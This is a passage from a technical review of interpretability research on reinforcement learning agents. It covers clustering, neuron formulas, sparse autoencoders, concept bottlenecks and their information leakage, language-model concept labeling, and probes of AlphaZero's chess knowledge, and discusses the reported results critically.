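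One of the three agents had learned by imitating GnuGo, the Go program used as the opponent in every test. During play, all its positions fell into a single cluster, so the new policy had no information about the board. It still won 98% of its games against GnuGo with one fixed response. Winning on a board this small therefore doesn't require concepts that capture Go strategy, so a good score is weak evidence that an agent has learned them.

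Pravetz also tried to transfer a policy from one agent to another by pairing up their clusters. In the two successful cases, the transferred policy won 69.5% and 76.4% of its games. In the first case, the win rate without the pairing was 9.2%. These results don't establish that different agents form the same concepts, because the pairing compares activations neuron by neuron, and there is no reason for neuron 5 in one network to correspond to neuron 5 in another that started from different random weights. The similarity of the paired clusters also didn't predict success, and random pairings gave win rates from 0% to 96%, with an average of 48.4%.

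The same method failed on the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball. One agent's reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz attributes the failure to k-means grouping frames that the network represents similarly, when the right move depends on how the ball is moving. A cluster can then contain situations that require opposite moves, which makes it too coarse even for a state abstraction that preserves only the best action.

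### Eight clusters that form during training

*Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) builds clustering into the agent's training. A small network compresses the agent's features into points on a plane while trying to keep similar situations close together. Eight movable centres divide the plane into clusters, and the policy receives the cluster number along with the ordinary features. The agents scored about as well as agents without this module.

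Fifteen people each watched video clips from two of three games, grouped by cluster. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the clips in a cluster showed the same skill, that the clips matched a written description, and that the skills helped them understand the agent. The average ratings were between 4.10 and 4.50. These are good ratings, but other descriptions might have fit the clips equally well.

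In the game Ninja, the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom at the far right. Zhang and colleagues described one cluster as moving to the right edge and touching the mushroom, but when they looked at individual frames, they found that the wall at the right edge mattered rather than the mushroom. In one episode, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge near the wall, still in this cluster, with no mushroom in view. The wall and the mushroom usually appear together, so the cluster was ambiguous until an unusual episode showed the wall without the mushroom.

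Another Ninja cluster had two interpretations: walking from the starting point, and crossing the first platform to jump to the next ledge when there was no higher ledge to aim for. Zhang and colleagues chose eight clusters so that most would have a single meaning, and they acknowledge that a few might have two. The number of clusters therefore reflects their judgement about what is readable, as well as the structure of the agent's features.

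Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents group situations by meaning without outside constraints. Their method weakens this conclusion because it adds losses that pull similar features together during training. When they plotted the features with t-SNE, a standard way of plotting high-dimensional data, those of an ordinary agent spread out without clear clusters, while those of their modified agent formed many small clusters.

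They also show that a situation keeps its place on their map when other situations are left out or the plot's seed changes. Any trained network that handles each situation separately has this property. It does not show whether a newly trained agent would form the same eight clusters. Retraining the agent to check would be a stricter test than PRISM's refits, which kept the agent fixed.

### What a long formula says about a neuron

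Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, return to single neurons and allow their descriptions to be complicated. The analyst first writes simple yes/no concepts, such as "the player's cards add up to 17". The method records a neuron in 10,000 states and counts it as on when its activation is above 0. It then searches for the formula that best matches those states, using at most five simple concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not". The match is the Jaccard score:

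J = (states where the neuron is on and the formula is true) / (states where at least one of these holds)

The table shows some of the formulas for Blackjack, a card game in which the player decides whether to take another card, and for LunarLander, in which the agent steers a spacecraft to a landing pad.

| Game and neuron | Best formula found | Simple concepts used | Factors involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
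| Blackjack, 28 | player's total is 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21 | 5 | player's total |
| Blackjack, 17 | dealer's card is 7, 8, 9 or 10 | 4 | dealer's card |
| Blackjack, 60 | a mixture of a total of 20 or 21, no usable ace, and a dealer's 10 | 4 | player's total, ace, dealer's card |
| LunarLander, 5 | a mixture of conditions on position, tilt and speed | 5 | horizontal position, tilt, horizontal speed |

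The number of factors in a neuron's formula is a better sign of coupling than the formula's length, which depends more on the analysts' vocabulary. Neuron 28 needs five simple concepts only because the analysts gave each total its own concept. If they had included "the total is at least 17", the formula would have had one term. LunarLander's neuron 5 also needs five concepts, but they involve three factors that people treat as separate. The search stops at five concepts, so it could miss further factors.

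The formula for neuron 5 is hard to summarise even though every term is clear:

(not X₁ and not T₁ and (V or X₂)) or T₂

X₁ means that the lander's horizontal position is between −0.25 and 0, where 0 is the centre, and X₂ means that it is between 0.25 and 0.4. T₁ is a tilt between −1 and −0.15, T₂ is a tilt between 0.15 and 1, and V is a horizontal speed between −0.4 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues tested the formula by moving the lander from 0.27 to −0.24. The neuron's activation fell from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent fired its main engine instead of its left one. According to the formula, the neuron would switch on again at −0.26 with the same tilt and speed, so it does not simply mean "right of centre", as this test alone might suggest.

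In Blackjack, changing the player's total from 20 to 14 switched neuron 28 off, and the agent asked for another card. Such tests support the descriptions of what activates a neuron. They are weaker evidence about what the neuron does, because changing the game state alters the other neurons too. Isolating a neuron's effect would require intervening on the neuron itself.

The match scores also need careful interpretation. Neuron 28 scored 0.92, which leaves little unexplained, but neuron 60 scored only 0.60, so the neuron and its formula differed in two-fifths of the states where either was active. Neuron 6 scored 0.89 with "the total is not 9, 10 or 11", but that formula is true in most hands, so even a neuron that was always on would match it well. The search also returns only the best-scoring formula, so it doesn't show whether another scored almost as well.

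### A Sokoban agent with readable channels

Sparse autoencoders aim to undo superposition by turning a layer's activations h into a longer list of features, z = E(h). With D for the decoder, a common form of the training loss is

‖D(E(h)) − h‖² + β · Σ|zⱼ|

A sparse autoencoder's training loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on feature activity. With three features, the autoencoder could assign one each to the spikes, ladders and coins. The analyst chooses the number of features and the strength of the penalty.

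Limiting activity can also couple factors that occur together. Suppose a network represents two factors by directions of length 1 at right angles, and both factors are present. Suppose also that the decoder's directions all have length 1, as they often do. Two separate features, each with activation 1, then incur a penalty of 2β. A single feature along the diagonal can reconstruct the same activations with an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41β. If the factors always occur together in the agent's experience, the penalty therefore favors the combined feature, regardless of how the network uses them.

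Extracting concepts from one well-studied agent didn't require a sparse autoencoder. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three main layers with 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every square of the 10×10 board. The agent learned from reward alone, without concept labels.

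The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the 32 channel activations at each square, with 16 to 64 times as many features as channels. They chose autoencoders that reconstructed the activations well and picked out interpretable features by eye. Every interpretable feature they found already existed as a single channel. The table compares F1 scores (out of 100) for some of these concepts.

| Concept | Single channel | Sparse autoencoder feature |
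| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent will move left next | 85.1 | 76.2 |
| The agent will move right next | 91.7 | 85.8 |
| Target square | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| Box or target not yet solved | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Target with a box on it | 93.0 | 91.6 |

For the four directions of movement, the channels beat the autoencoder features by 5.9 points on average. For fixed properties of the board, the two were about equal. Linear probes with access to all the channels predicted moves about as well as single channels did, so combining channels added little. The comparison covers only seven concepts, and features picked by eye may not include everything the autoencoders learned. Even so, an agent trained on reward had put several human concepts into single channels, although its objective did not require this.

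Even a readable channel can have a second meaning. In the channel for unsolved boxes and targets, high values mark those squares, while strongly negative values mark targets with a box on them. A square can't be both, so one number can represent either without confusion. Someone who looked only at high activations would miss the second meaning.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then inspected all 96 channels of the same network:

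| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
| --- | --- |
| One direction of movement, for a box or the agent | 38 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Two or more directions of movement | 29 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

Nearly half the channels have a fairly simple label, 30% combine directions, and 22% have no label. The researchers labeled the channels by inspection, but interventions support many of the labels. The researchers changed the movement channels in ways that, according to the labels, should make the agent choose a different move. This worked in 88.1% of cases, and in about 99% for the channels that represent the agent's next move. These tests are more informative than PRISM's overrides because they used the original network and checked whether the agent took the action expected from the label.

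Using an automatic version of the labelling, the researchers also found the same kinds of channels in four other networks trained from different seeds. The labels leave out some detail, though. Six channels represent a box moving right, some for the next few steps and others for later in the plan. The agent needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions at different times. Labelling all six "box moves right from here" would not explain why they sometimes differ.

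This is strong evidence against the view that trained agents always have entangled units. The reasons this network is so readable are less clear. Sokoban has few kinds of object and only four moves, so 32 channels per layer may be enough without much superposition. The network also repeats the same computation on every square, so a channel needn't encode position. Many of its operations act on each channel separately, so an arbitrary rotation of the channels would change what the network computes. An agent in a richer game, with a network that lacks these properties, might be much harder to read.

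### Features for guessing a hidden rule

Sparse autoencoders gave a more mixed picture in a game where the agent has to work out a rule. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a board with nine objects that the agent has to sort into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines the right bucket for each shape, and the two rules disagree about every shape:

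| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| circle | 0 | 1 |
| star | 1 | 3 |
| square | 2 | 0 |
| triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent learns only whether the game accepts each move. It typically tries the bucket that one rule requires and switches to the other rule if the game rejects the move.

Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activations and looked for features that matched the chosen shape or bucket. For each concept, they grouped all the features with a precision of at least 0.8, meaning that the concept was present in at least 80% of the cases where the feature was active. At least one feature in a bucket's group was active in 100% of the cases where the agent chose that bucket, but the agent chose that bucket in only 51.3% of the cases where any feature in the group was active. For shapes, the corresponding figures were 78.5%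 and 72.2%.

A group of features can define a concept much less precisely than each feature does alone, because their errors add up. Suppose five features are each active in ten cases, eight right and two wrong, so each is 80% precise. If they share the same eight right cases but their wrong cases are all different, the group is active in 18 cases and right in eight, or 44%.

Some individual features had precise but coupled meanings. One was active mainly at the start of an episode, when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. Another was active when the agent correctly put a square in bucket 2. Tan and colleagues interpret such features as parts of a strategy. On this interpretation, the circle feature represents a test of rule 2. These moves succeeded about half the time, as expected before the agent knows the rule.

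The feature also fits the simpler description "circle into bucket 1 at the start". If it represented the test itself, it should also respond when the agent tests rule 2 by putting a triangle in bucket 2, which the agent did in one of the published episodes. The feature's profile, based on the 64 decisions that activated it most, contains circles. This favours the simpler description, but weaker activations might look different.

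The analysts' choices may have encouraged these combinations. The features had to predict the agent's scores for its possible actions as well as reconstruct the network's activations, and each action consists of an object and a bucket. Tan and colleagues also didn't change any features to see how the agent would respond, so the study shows what correlates with its decisions, not what causes them. They limit their main conclusion to the two-rule game.

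### Features that detect one concept and change several

When researchers do change a feature, its effects can be broader than its label suggests. *From Isolation to Entanglement* tested this in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. As mentioned earlier, most features responded to a single concept. The researchers then took the feature that best matched each concept, set it to five times its highest recorded activation, and measured how the final layer's representation of all the concepts changed. They defined

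selectivity = |change in the feature's own concept| / sum of |changes in the other concepts|

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder, so the combined effect on other concepts was usually larger than the effect on the intended one. Some of this may come from adding up many small effects, and such a strong change may also put a model in a state it would never reach on its own. A few features did much better, with selectivity as high as 1.29.

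The side effects occurred because each feature affected several concepts, not because the features interacted. When the researchers changed two features together, the effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. One possible reason for the side effects, which the work takes from earlier research, is that the features that detect a concept in the input are often not the ones that control it in the output.

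Disentanglement is defined by what makes a feature change, so a disentangled feature can still have mixed effects on later computation. For example, someone might switch off a feature that responds only to enemies to find out how the agent uses information about enemies. If the feature also affects how the agent treats walls, the agent's behaviour will change for both reasons. Such side effects could have contributed to the drop in the StarCraft team's win rate when Sun and colleagues fixed the slot labelled "enemy 3".

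The evidence for this comes from language models, so it is an inference that it also happens in reinforcement learning agents. The Sokoban interventions give some reason to doubt that it always does, since changing a channel usually produced a move that its label predicted. But Taufeeque and colleagues counted how often the intended kind of change occurred, not what else changed in the agent's plan. A closer test would be to find a feature for each of several known factors in a simulator, change one feature at a time, and measure the effect on the agent's response to every factor.

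## Do human labels or language models settle what a concept means?

A name given to a unit after training has to fit whatever the unit already computes. A designer can instead choose the names first and train each unit to match its own. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this for teams of robots. They use the joint loss introduced earlier, L_RL + λL_C, with λ = 10 and

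L_C = average over visited states of Σⱼ error(ĉⱼ(s), cⱼ(s))

Here cⱼ(s) is the correct value of concept j in state s, and ĉⱼ(s) is the unit's prediction. The error is the squared difference between them for numbers such as distances, and a form of cross-entropy for categories. Cross-entropy is low when the unit gives the correct category a high probability.

In the key-and-door game, all 24 codes earn full reward, but this loss favors the only one whose first unit matches the value of "holds the key" and whose second matches the value of "door open" in every state that occurs. The labels rule out the other 23, including those with the right factors in the wrong order.

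However, the loss compares units with labels only in states the agent visits. It also requires the label to be readable from the unit, but allows the unit to carry other information.

### Three hundred labelled states instead of four million

Joint training needs the correct concept values for every state the agent visits. A simulator can supply them automatically, but a person can't label millions of frames. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of labels needed with a three-part method.

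- **Iterative training.** The agent plays with its current policy, and an annotator labels some of the states it reached. The concept network g trains on those labels, and then g stays frozen while f trains on reward. Repeating this matters because a skilled agent reaches states that a beginner never sees.
- **Decorrelation.** Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the method keeps each state with only a small probability, 10% in most of the games.
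- **Active learning.** Five copies of the concept network each predict the concepts, and the annotator labels the states on which they disagree most. For a concept with separate values, disagreement is 1 minus the share of copies that give the most common answer. If three copies predict "open" and two predict "shut", it is 0.4.

The table gives average results over five training runs. The concept error is a mean squared error for the cart task and the share of wrong values for the other tasks.

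| Game | Labelled states | Reward, share of maximum | Concept error | Reward with GPT-4o's labels | Concept error with GPT-4o's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 100% | 0.02 | 6% | 0.25 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 99% | 5% | 83% | 31% |
| Avoid moving obstacles | 300 | 99% | 0% | 88% | 13% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 100% | 5% | 22% | 98% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 100% | 24% | 13% | 71% |

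Joint training earned about the same reward on the same games but used between 1 and 15 million labels. In DoorKey, it used 4 million. The choice of which states to label also matters. A DoorKey agent that used its 300 labels on the first 300 states it met got 46% of its concept values wrong and earned 46% of the maximum reward.

The "human" labels in these experiments came from the games' source code or memory, so the results show how few error-free labels are enough. Each labelled state includes a value for every concept, so 300 states in DoorKey, which has twelve concepts, contain 3,600 values.

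The Pong results suggest that reward is a poor measure of whether an agent's concepts are correct. Ye and colleagues' agent earned full reward with 24% of its concept values wrong, and an agent that labelled only the first 5,000 states earned 98% of full reward with 54% wrong. Many of these errors may be small, because some Pong concepts have hundreds of possible values and a near miss counts as wrong. However, f can also compensate for consistent mistakes, as it can for any reversible recoding, so the agent may play well even when some of its units have the wrong names.

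The same thing may have happened in DoorKey with GPT-4o as the annotator. GPT-4o mislabeled "door open" in 38% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing, yet the agent trained on its labels still earned 83% of the maximum reward. GPT-4o did much worse when the concepts involved speeds or exact screen coordinates. It is a 2024 model, and newer models may well do better, but these experiments can't show by how much.

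A concept can be coupled even when its labels are correct. The DoorKey list has no concept for holding the key. Instead, Ye and colleagues tell GPT-4o to report the key's position as (0, 0) when the key is no longer on the board, so "key position" covers both where the key is and whether the agent has picked it up. "Can move right" is also coupled, because it depends on the agent's position, the walls, the key and the door together. A reader who knows the definitions can follow both concepts, but someone who sees only the name "key position" will mistake (0, 0) for a real location.

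### What the decimals carry

A unit can match its label in every state and still leak other information to the policy. Suppose that in the key-and-door game, a guard sometimes patrols behind the door, and the agent should wait until the guard leaves. The concept list includes "door open" but has no concept for the guard.

| Situation | Output of the "door open" unit | Rounded to yes or no | Cross-entropy | Agent's action |
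| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door shut | 0.10 | shut | 0.11 | unlock |
| Door open, no guard | 0.62 | open | 0.48 | walk through |
| Door open, guard nearby | 0.71 | open | 0.34 | wait |

In joint training, the reward changes the concept network as well as the policy. If the unit's output differs slightly when the guard is there, the policy can use the difference to avoid the guard. This earns more reward, so training widens the difference. The concept loss pulls both outputs towards 1, but this pull weakens as the predictions improve. The policy can still distinguish outputs of 0.990 and 0.999, although their losses are only 0.010 and 0.001. Distinguishing them is easier if the policy reads the unit's value before it is converted into a probability, because those values are about 4.6 and 6.9.

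Concept accuracy is 100% throughout, but an explanation that the agent walked on "because the door was open" leaves out the guard. A concept intervention can also backfire. If someone sets the unit to 1, meaning "certainly open", the agent will wait, because the policy has learned to treat any output above about 0.65 as a sign of the guard.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that this weakness is built into the training objective. The concept loss maximizes the mutual information I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ) between a unit and its concept. A unit that stored the entire image would satisfy that requirement. They therefore add a second requirement, to minimize

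I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ)

This is the information that the unit gives about the image X once the true value of the concept is known. At zero, the unit depends on the image only through its concept. Almudévar and colleagues prove that one can minimize this quantity by training the unit's value to be predictable from the label alone. With the Gaussian distributions they use, the penalty for a yes/no concept becomes a squared distance from a fixed target:

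γ · (z − 3)² if the concept is true, and γ · (z + 3)² if it is false

where z is the unit's value and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the penalty would pull the unit towards 3 whenever the door is open, with or without the guard. The method also adds random noise to each unit, which makes small differences harder to read.

To measure leakage, they pick a factor N that isn't on the concept list. They train one classifier to predict N from the true concepts C and another to predict it from the true concepts and the units Z together. Leakage is the share of the uncertainty about N that the units remove:

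leakage = [H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The table shows the average over factors that Almudévar and colleagues treated as relevant to the task.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, standard bottleneck | Leakage, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, standard bottleneck | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
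| MPI3D (objects) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (computer-drawn shapes) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (varied photographs) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The task in the first two rows was to name an object's shape from a concept list that didn't include shape. The standard bottleneck did this almost perfectly, so its concept values must have encoded the shape in their decimals. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to about the level of two other models that pass on only yes/no concept values. A bottleneck that really restricts information therefore loses accuracy, and the loss is large when the concept list is incomplete.

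The leakage score covers only the factors someone thinks to test. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, the score fell to 2.5%, yet the model still named every shape correctly because shape, which wasn't among the tested factors, was still leaking. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest penalty removed very little leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues concede that removing it completely is difficult when images vary a lot. That may also hold for visually rich games, but they tested only image classifiers.

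Ye and colleagues' agents are partly protected from extra information in the concept units. When a concept has discrete values, the policy f receives only the most likely one, so 0.62 and 0.71 both reach it as "open". Training f on reward also can't directly add information to the units, because g is frozen during that training. In the cart task, however, the concepts are continuous, so f receives their exact values.

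### Correcting some concepts and not others

If each unit had exactly the meaning of its label, correcting a wrong value should usually help. Zabounidis and colleagues tested this in a game of tag. One team of robots tries to reach a goal, and the other defends it by tagging the attackers. Only the defenders learn. The attackers sweep left, sweep right or move at random. The defenders' policy uses five kinds of concept:

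- Range: whether an opponent is close enough to tag
- Strategy: which of the three plans the attackers are following
- Target: which attacker to pursue
- Orientation: the angle to each opponent
- Position: the distance to each opponent

In the "hard" version, the policy receives only these concepts. During a test, a program can overwrite any of them with the correct value at every step. The table shows how often the defenders won with two robots on each side. The policy was trained in simulation and used on the real robots without further training.

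| Concepts corrected | Win rate in simulation | Win rate with real robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Range, Strategy and Target | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Orientation and Position | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| all except Strategy | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| all | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Two partial corrections in simulation and one with real robots gave a lower win rate than no correction. Zabounidis and colleagues call the drop in simulation paradoxical. With the real robots, correcting everything except Strategy surprisingly did worse than correcting only Orientation and Position. They attribute this to the correction of Range and Target, which they report made the predictions of Strategy less accurate. They also mention that correcting only Orientation and Position led to more collisions, which made the robots easier to tag.

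An overwritten value can't change another concept's prediction in the same step, because the network has already made that prediction. But it changes how the robots move, which changes what they observe next. The network also has a memory of earlier observations. On this account, the cause is a dependence between concepts that arises through play, not inside a single unit.

Leakage could produce similar results, because the policy takes probabilities and continuous values as input, and overwriting them would erase any extra information it had learned to use. Zabounidis and colleagues didn't measure leakage, so their experiment can't rule it out. But overwriting Range, Strategy and Target did no harm in simulation, which suggests that the policy wasn't relying much on extra information in those three.

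The drops may be due to chance. Each policy played 100 simulated games, so 0.83 against 0.78 is a difference of five wins. With real robots, each policy played 20 games, so 0.25 against 0.20 is a difference of one win, and 0.80 against 0.60 is a difference of four. The improvement from correcting everything, from five wins to 19, is much less likely to be due to chance.

Other interventions do support the labels. When Zabounidis and colleagues fixed Strategy at "left" or "right", the defending team moved to that side. When they fixed Range at "within range", the defenders tried to tag far more often. But units trained in simulation matched their labels far less often on the real robots, where the error rate rose from 7% to 53% for Strategy and from 20% to 92% for Target.

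### Language models as the source of concepts

A language model can choose the concepts as well as label them. iTRACE, a system that *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces, uses three steps to do both:

1. GPT-4o receives sample screens and a short description of the game, and lists the features that matter for decisions. For a skiing game, these include the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's horizontal speed.
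2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a program that computes these features from an image already divided into objects. The researchers request 50 programs and keep the version that most of them agree on.
3. A small vision network learns to copy the program's output from 7,000 images, because running the program during training would be about 20,000 times slower.

A decision tree then learns from reward to choose actions using these features. In all three test environments, it scored close to an ordinary network given the raw image, and higher than a less readable network given the same features.

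The program gives each concept an explicit definition that a person can read and run on any image, but the network that replaces it does not. In BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent has to find a red ball, the network matched the program on 97% to 100% of yes/no values. This is accuracy against the language model's program, not against human labels, so if the program mistakes a decoration for the skier, the network will score well by making the same mistake. In sample skiing images, the language model sometimes labeled the skier as decoration, although the final program worked well enough for the agent to ski.

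The researchers didn't test interpretability directly and treated good performance as indirect evidence of meaningful features. They report no measure of disentanglement, and at least one feature is coupled. In BabyAI, the ball's vertical position is set to −5 when no ball is in view, so the same number encodes both the ball's position and whether the agent can see a ball.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) measured disentanglement in image classifiers. They compared bottlenecks trained on expert labels with bottlenecks trained using three vision-language models, which are a type of foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). Every method used the same list of concepts.

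The quality of the labels varied greatly between datasets. On bird photographs, Grounding DINO had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%, measured against the experts' labels. Its precision was only 18% and its recall 64% on Shapes3D, which contains simple coloured shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the model's training data contained few such artificial images. Many reinforcement learning environments also look artificial, which may partly explain why GPT-4o performed poorly on them.

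Debole and colleagues scored disentanglement by training a second model to predict the true concepts from the learned units. The score is 1 if each unit helps predict only one concept, and 0 if each unit is equally useful for all of them. The score is computed from recorded data, so unlike the intervention test described earlier, it can't show whether a unit is coupled or the concepts just happen to occur together.

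They also used a different leakage score. To compute it, they rank the concepts by how closely their true values are related to the task, starting with the least related. If a classifier can predict the answer better from the learned versions of those concepts than from the true values, the learned versions must contain extra information. The score averages this advantage as more concepts are added, and ranges from 0 to 1. Each cell in the table gives disentanglement first and leakage second.

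| Source of concept supervision | Shapes3D | CelebA (celebrity faces) | CUB (birds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 0.99, 0.18 | 0.74, 0.41 | 0.75, 0.10 |
| LLaVA, yes/no answers | 0.20, 0.14 | 0.39, 0.99 | 0.27, 0.02 |
| CLIP, similarity scores | 0.28, 0.64 | 0.29, 0.53 | 0.19, 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO, yes/no answers | 0.24, 0.06 | 0.21, 0.92 | 0.60, 0.02 |

Expert labels gave the most disentangled units on every set of images, but they didn't prevent leakage. On the face images, the expert-labelled units for "big lips" and "bald" seemed to leak the most information about the person's gender, which the model had to predict.

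Low leakage isn't enough to make a unit readable either. On the birds, the CLIP-based model hardly leaked, but its disentanglement score was only 0.19. Task performance was also a poor guide. On Shapes3D, the CLIP-based model's F1 score on the task was 0.96, close to the expert-labelled model's 0.99, even though its units were much more entangled.

The concepts were also less accurate without expert labels. Debole and colleagues measured accuracy with the area under the ROC curve, which is normally 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The expert-labelled models scored 0.99, 0.75 and 0.91 on the three sets of images. The best scores without expert labels were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.79. The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because 0.31 would ordinarily be worse than guessing. Debole and colleagues used fairly small vision-language models and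 leave open how much larger ones would help.

### Choosing which named concepts to include

A long list of concepts is less likely to omit something the agent needs, but it takes more labelling and makes explanations longer. Raman and colleagues address this trade-off with an algorithm called Decision-Relevant Selection, which chooses at most k concepts from a longer list of named ones. It favours concepts that separate states with different action values. For two states s and s′, the difference is

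D(s, s′) = max over actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

Let ε be the largest such difference between any two states that have the same values for all the chosen concepts. These are the states the agent can't tell apart. The theory of approximate state abstraction then limits how much return the agent loses by using only those concepts:

loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a future reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 20,000 times ε, which is too loose to predict actual performance well unless ε is tiny. The limit is more useful as a reason to keep ε small.

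The algorithm samples states from an agent's play and looks for the set of concepts that minimizes the sum of D over all the pairs of states the concepts fail to separate. In the experiments, the concepts also had to separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the agent takes different actions. Raman and colleagues prove that a version without this requirement finds the smallest possible ε. The tested version also relaxes a constraint that the proof uses, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

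When the agent received perfect concept values, the algorithm beat three simpler ways of choosing a quarter of the available concepts in four of five environments. It beat the best alternative by 159% in the cart task, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in a grid world with a key and a door, and 5% in Boxing, but did poorly in Pong. With learned concept predictors, which make mistakes, the algorithm or a variant designed for such mistakes was best or close to best in all four environments tested.

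The agent also earned more reward with well-chosen concepts after a simulated user corrected half of them, 87% more in the grid world but only 0.5% more in Boxing. On the bird photographs, the algorithm picked the same 112 of 312 concepts that researchers usually pick by hand. This is weak evidence for the criterion, because choosing the concepts that vary most gave the same list.

The algorithm takes the meaning of each named concept as given, and its criterion doesn't favour simple meanings over coupled ones. Suppose the list for the key-and-door game contains "holds the key", "door open" and "ready to unlock", which is a suitable name for Unit A. Any two of these concepts separate all three states, so the criterion doesn't favour the first two. If the list contains both "door open" and "holds the key and door open", the algorithm can't distinguish between them, because they have the same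 value in every state it samples.

### The states that nobody labels

Using labelled concepts reduces performance slightly when the list covers everything the agent needs, and much more when it doesn't. In the two-against-two tag game, a hard model trained without Orientation and Position won 23% of its games, compared with 83% with all five kinds of concept. Zabounidis and colleagues also tried a "soft" version that adds unlabelled units to the named concepts. It won 51% with only Range, Strategy and Target named, although the result varied greatly between training runs.

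The unlabelled units let the designer leave concepts off the list, but the policy can then rely on information that no named concept describes. They also limit how much correcting the named concepts can help. With real robots, the soft model won two of 20 games without corrections and none when all its named concepts were corrected.

Labels don't remove correlations in the agent's experience either. The SCoBots in Pong followed the opponent's paddle even though humans had defined their concepts. Labels also can't separate two meanings that agree on every labelled state, such as the two readings of Unit B.

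The method of Ye and colleagues can't detect this, because it chooses states to label from the agent's own play. Its five copies of the concept network might well disagree about a state with an open door and an agent without a key, but that state never occurs in play, so it is never labelled. The grid of offsets in *GRAIL* includes positions the agent never reaches, so it can supply some of the missing cases, but this helps only as far as the language model's definition is right.

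In a simulator, a designer could build the missing state, label it and add it to the training data. The key and door example has only one such state. Ten yes/no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and the designer has to decide which are possible and worth labelling.

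## Can a concept be unfamiliar to people and still be clear?

A list of labelled concepts can contain only ideas that people already have words for, but an agent that learns its own concepts isn't limited to these. If nobody can name one of its units, the unit may have no single meaning, or it may have one that people have no word for.

Unit A marks the moment to unlock the door, a definite meaning that a player could learn from a few examples. A new word wouldn't make the meaning of the neuron that responded to spikes, ladders and coins much clearer.

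To test whether a unit is clear, one can study its behaviour in a modest number of situations and check whether that predicts its behaviour in new ones. The new situations must include combinations that ordinary play leaves out, or Unit B will pass under either of its two readings. Getting the same output from the same input doesn't show that a unit is clear, because a trained network usually does that even when a neuron mixes unrelated objects. PRISM's clusters of Go positions are hard to test because refitting changes which positions belong together.

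Familiarity needs a different test, which is whether a person can learn to apply the concept from examples. The person sees situations where the unit is on and others where it is off, then sorts new ones. They don't have to define the concept, just as people can recognise a friend's handwriting without being able to describe it. Like alignment, the result depends on who takes the test, so a unit can be perfectly regular and still be too hard for a particular person to learn.

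### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its neural network takes a position and estimates the result of the game and the probability of each move. A tree search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations before the program moves.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for familiar concepts in the network. They treated a concept as any function c that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of their concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and they wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe to the activations z of one layer by minimizing

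average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ · Σ|wᵢ|

The second term keeps most of the weights w at zero, so the probe has to rely on a few activations. For yes/no concepts, the probe also converts its output into a probability. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. They repeated this for 20 layers and many stages of training.

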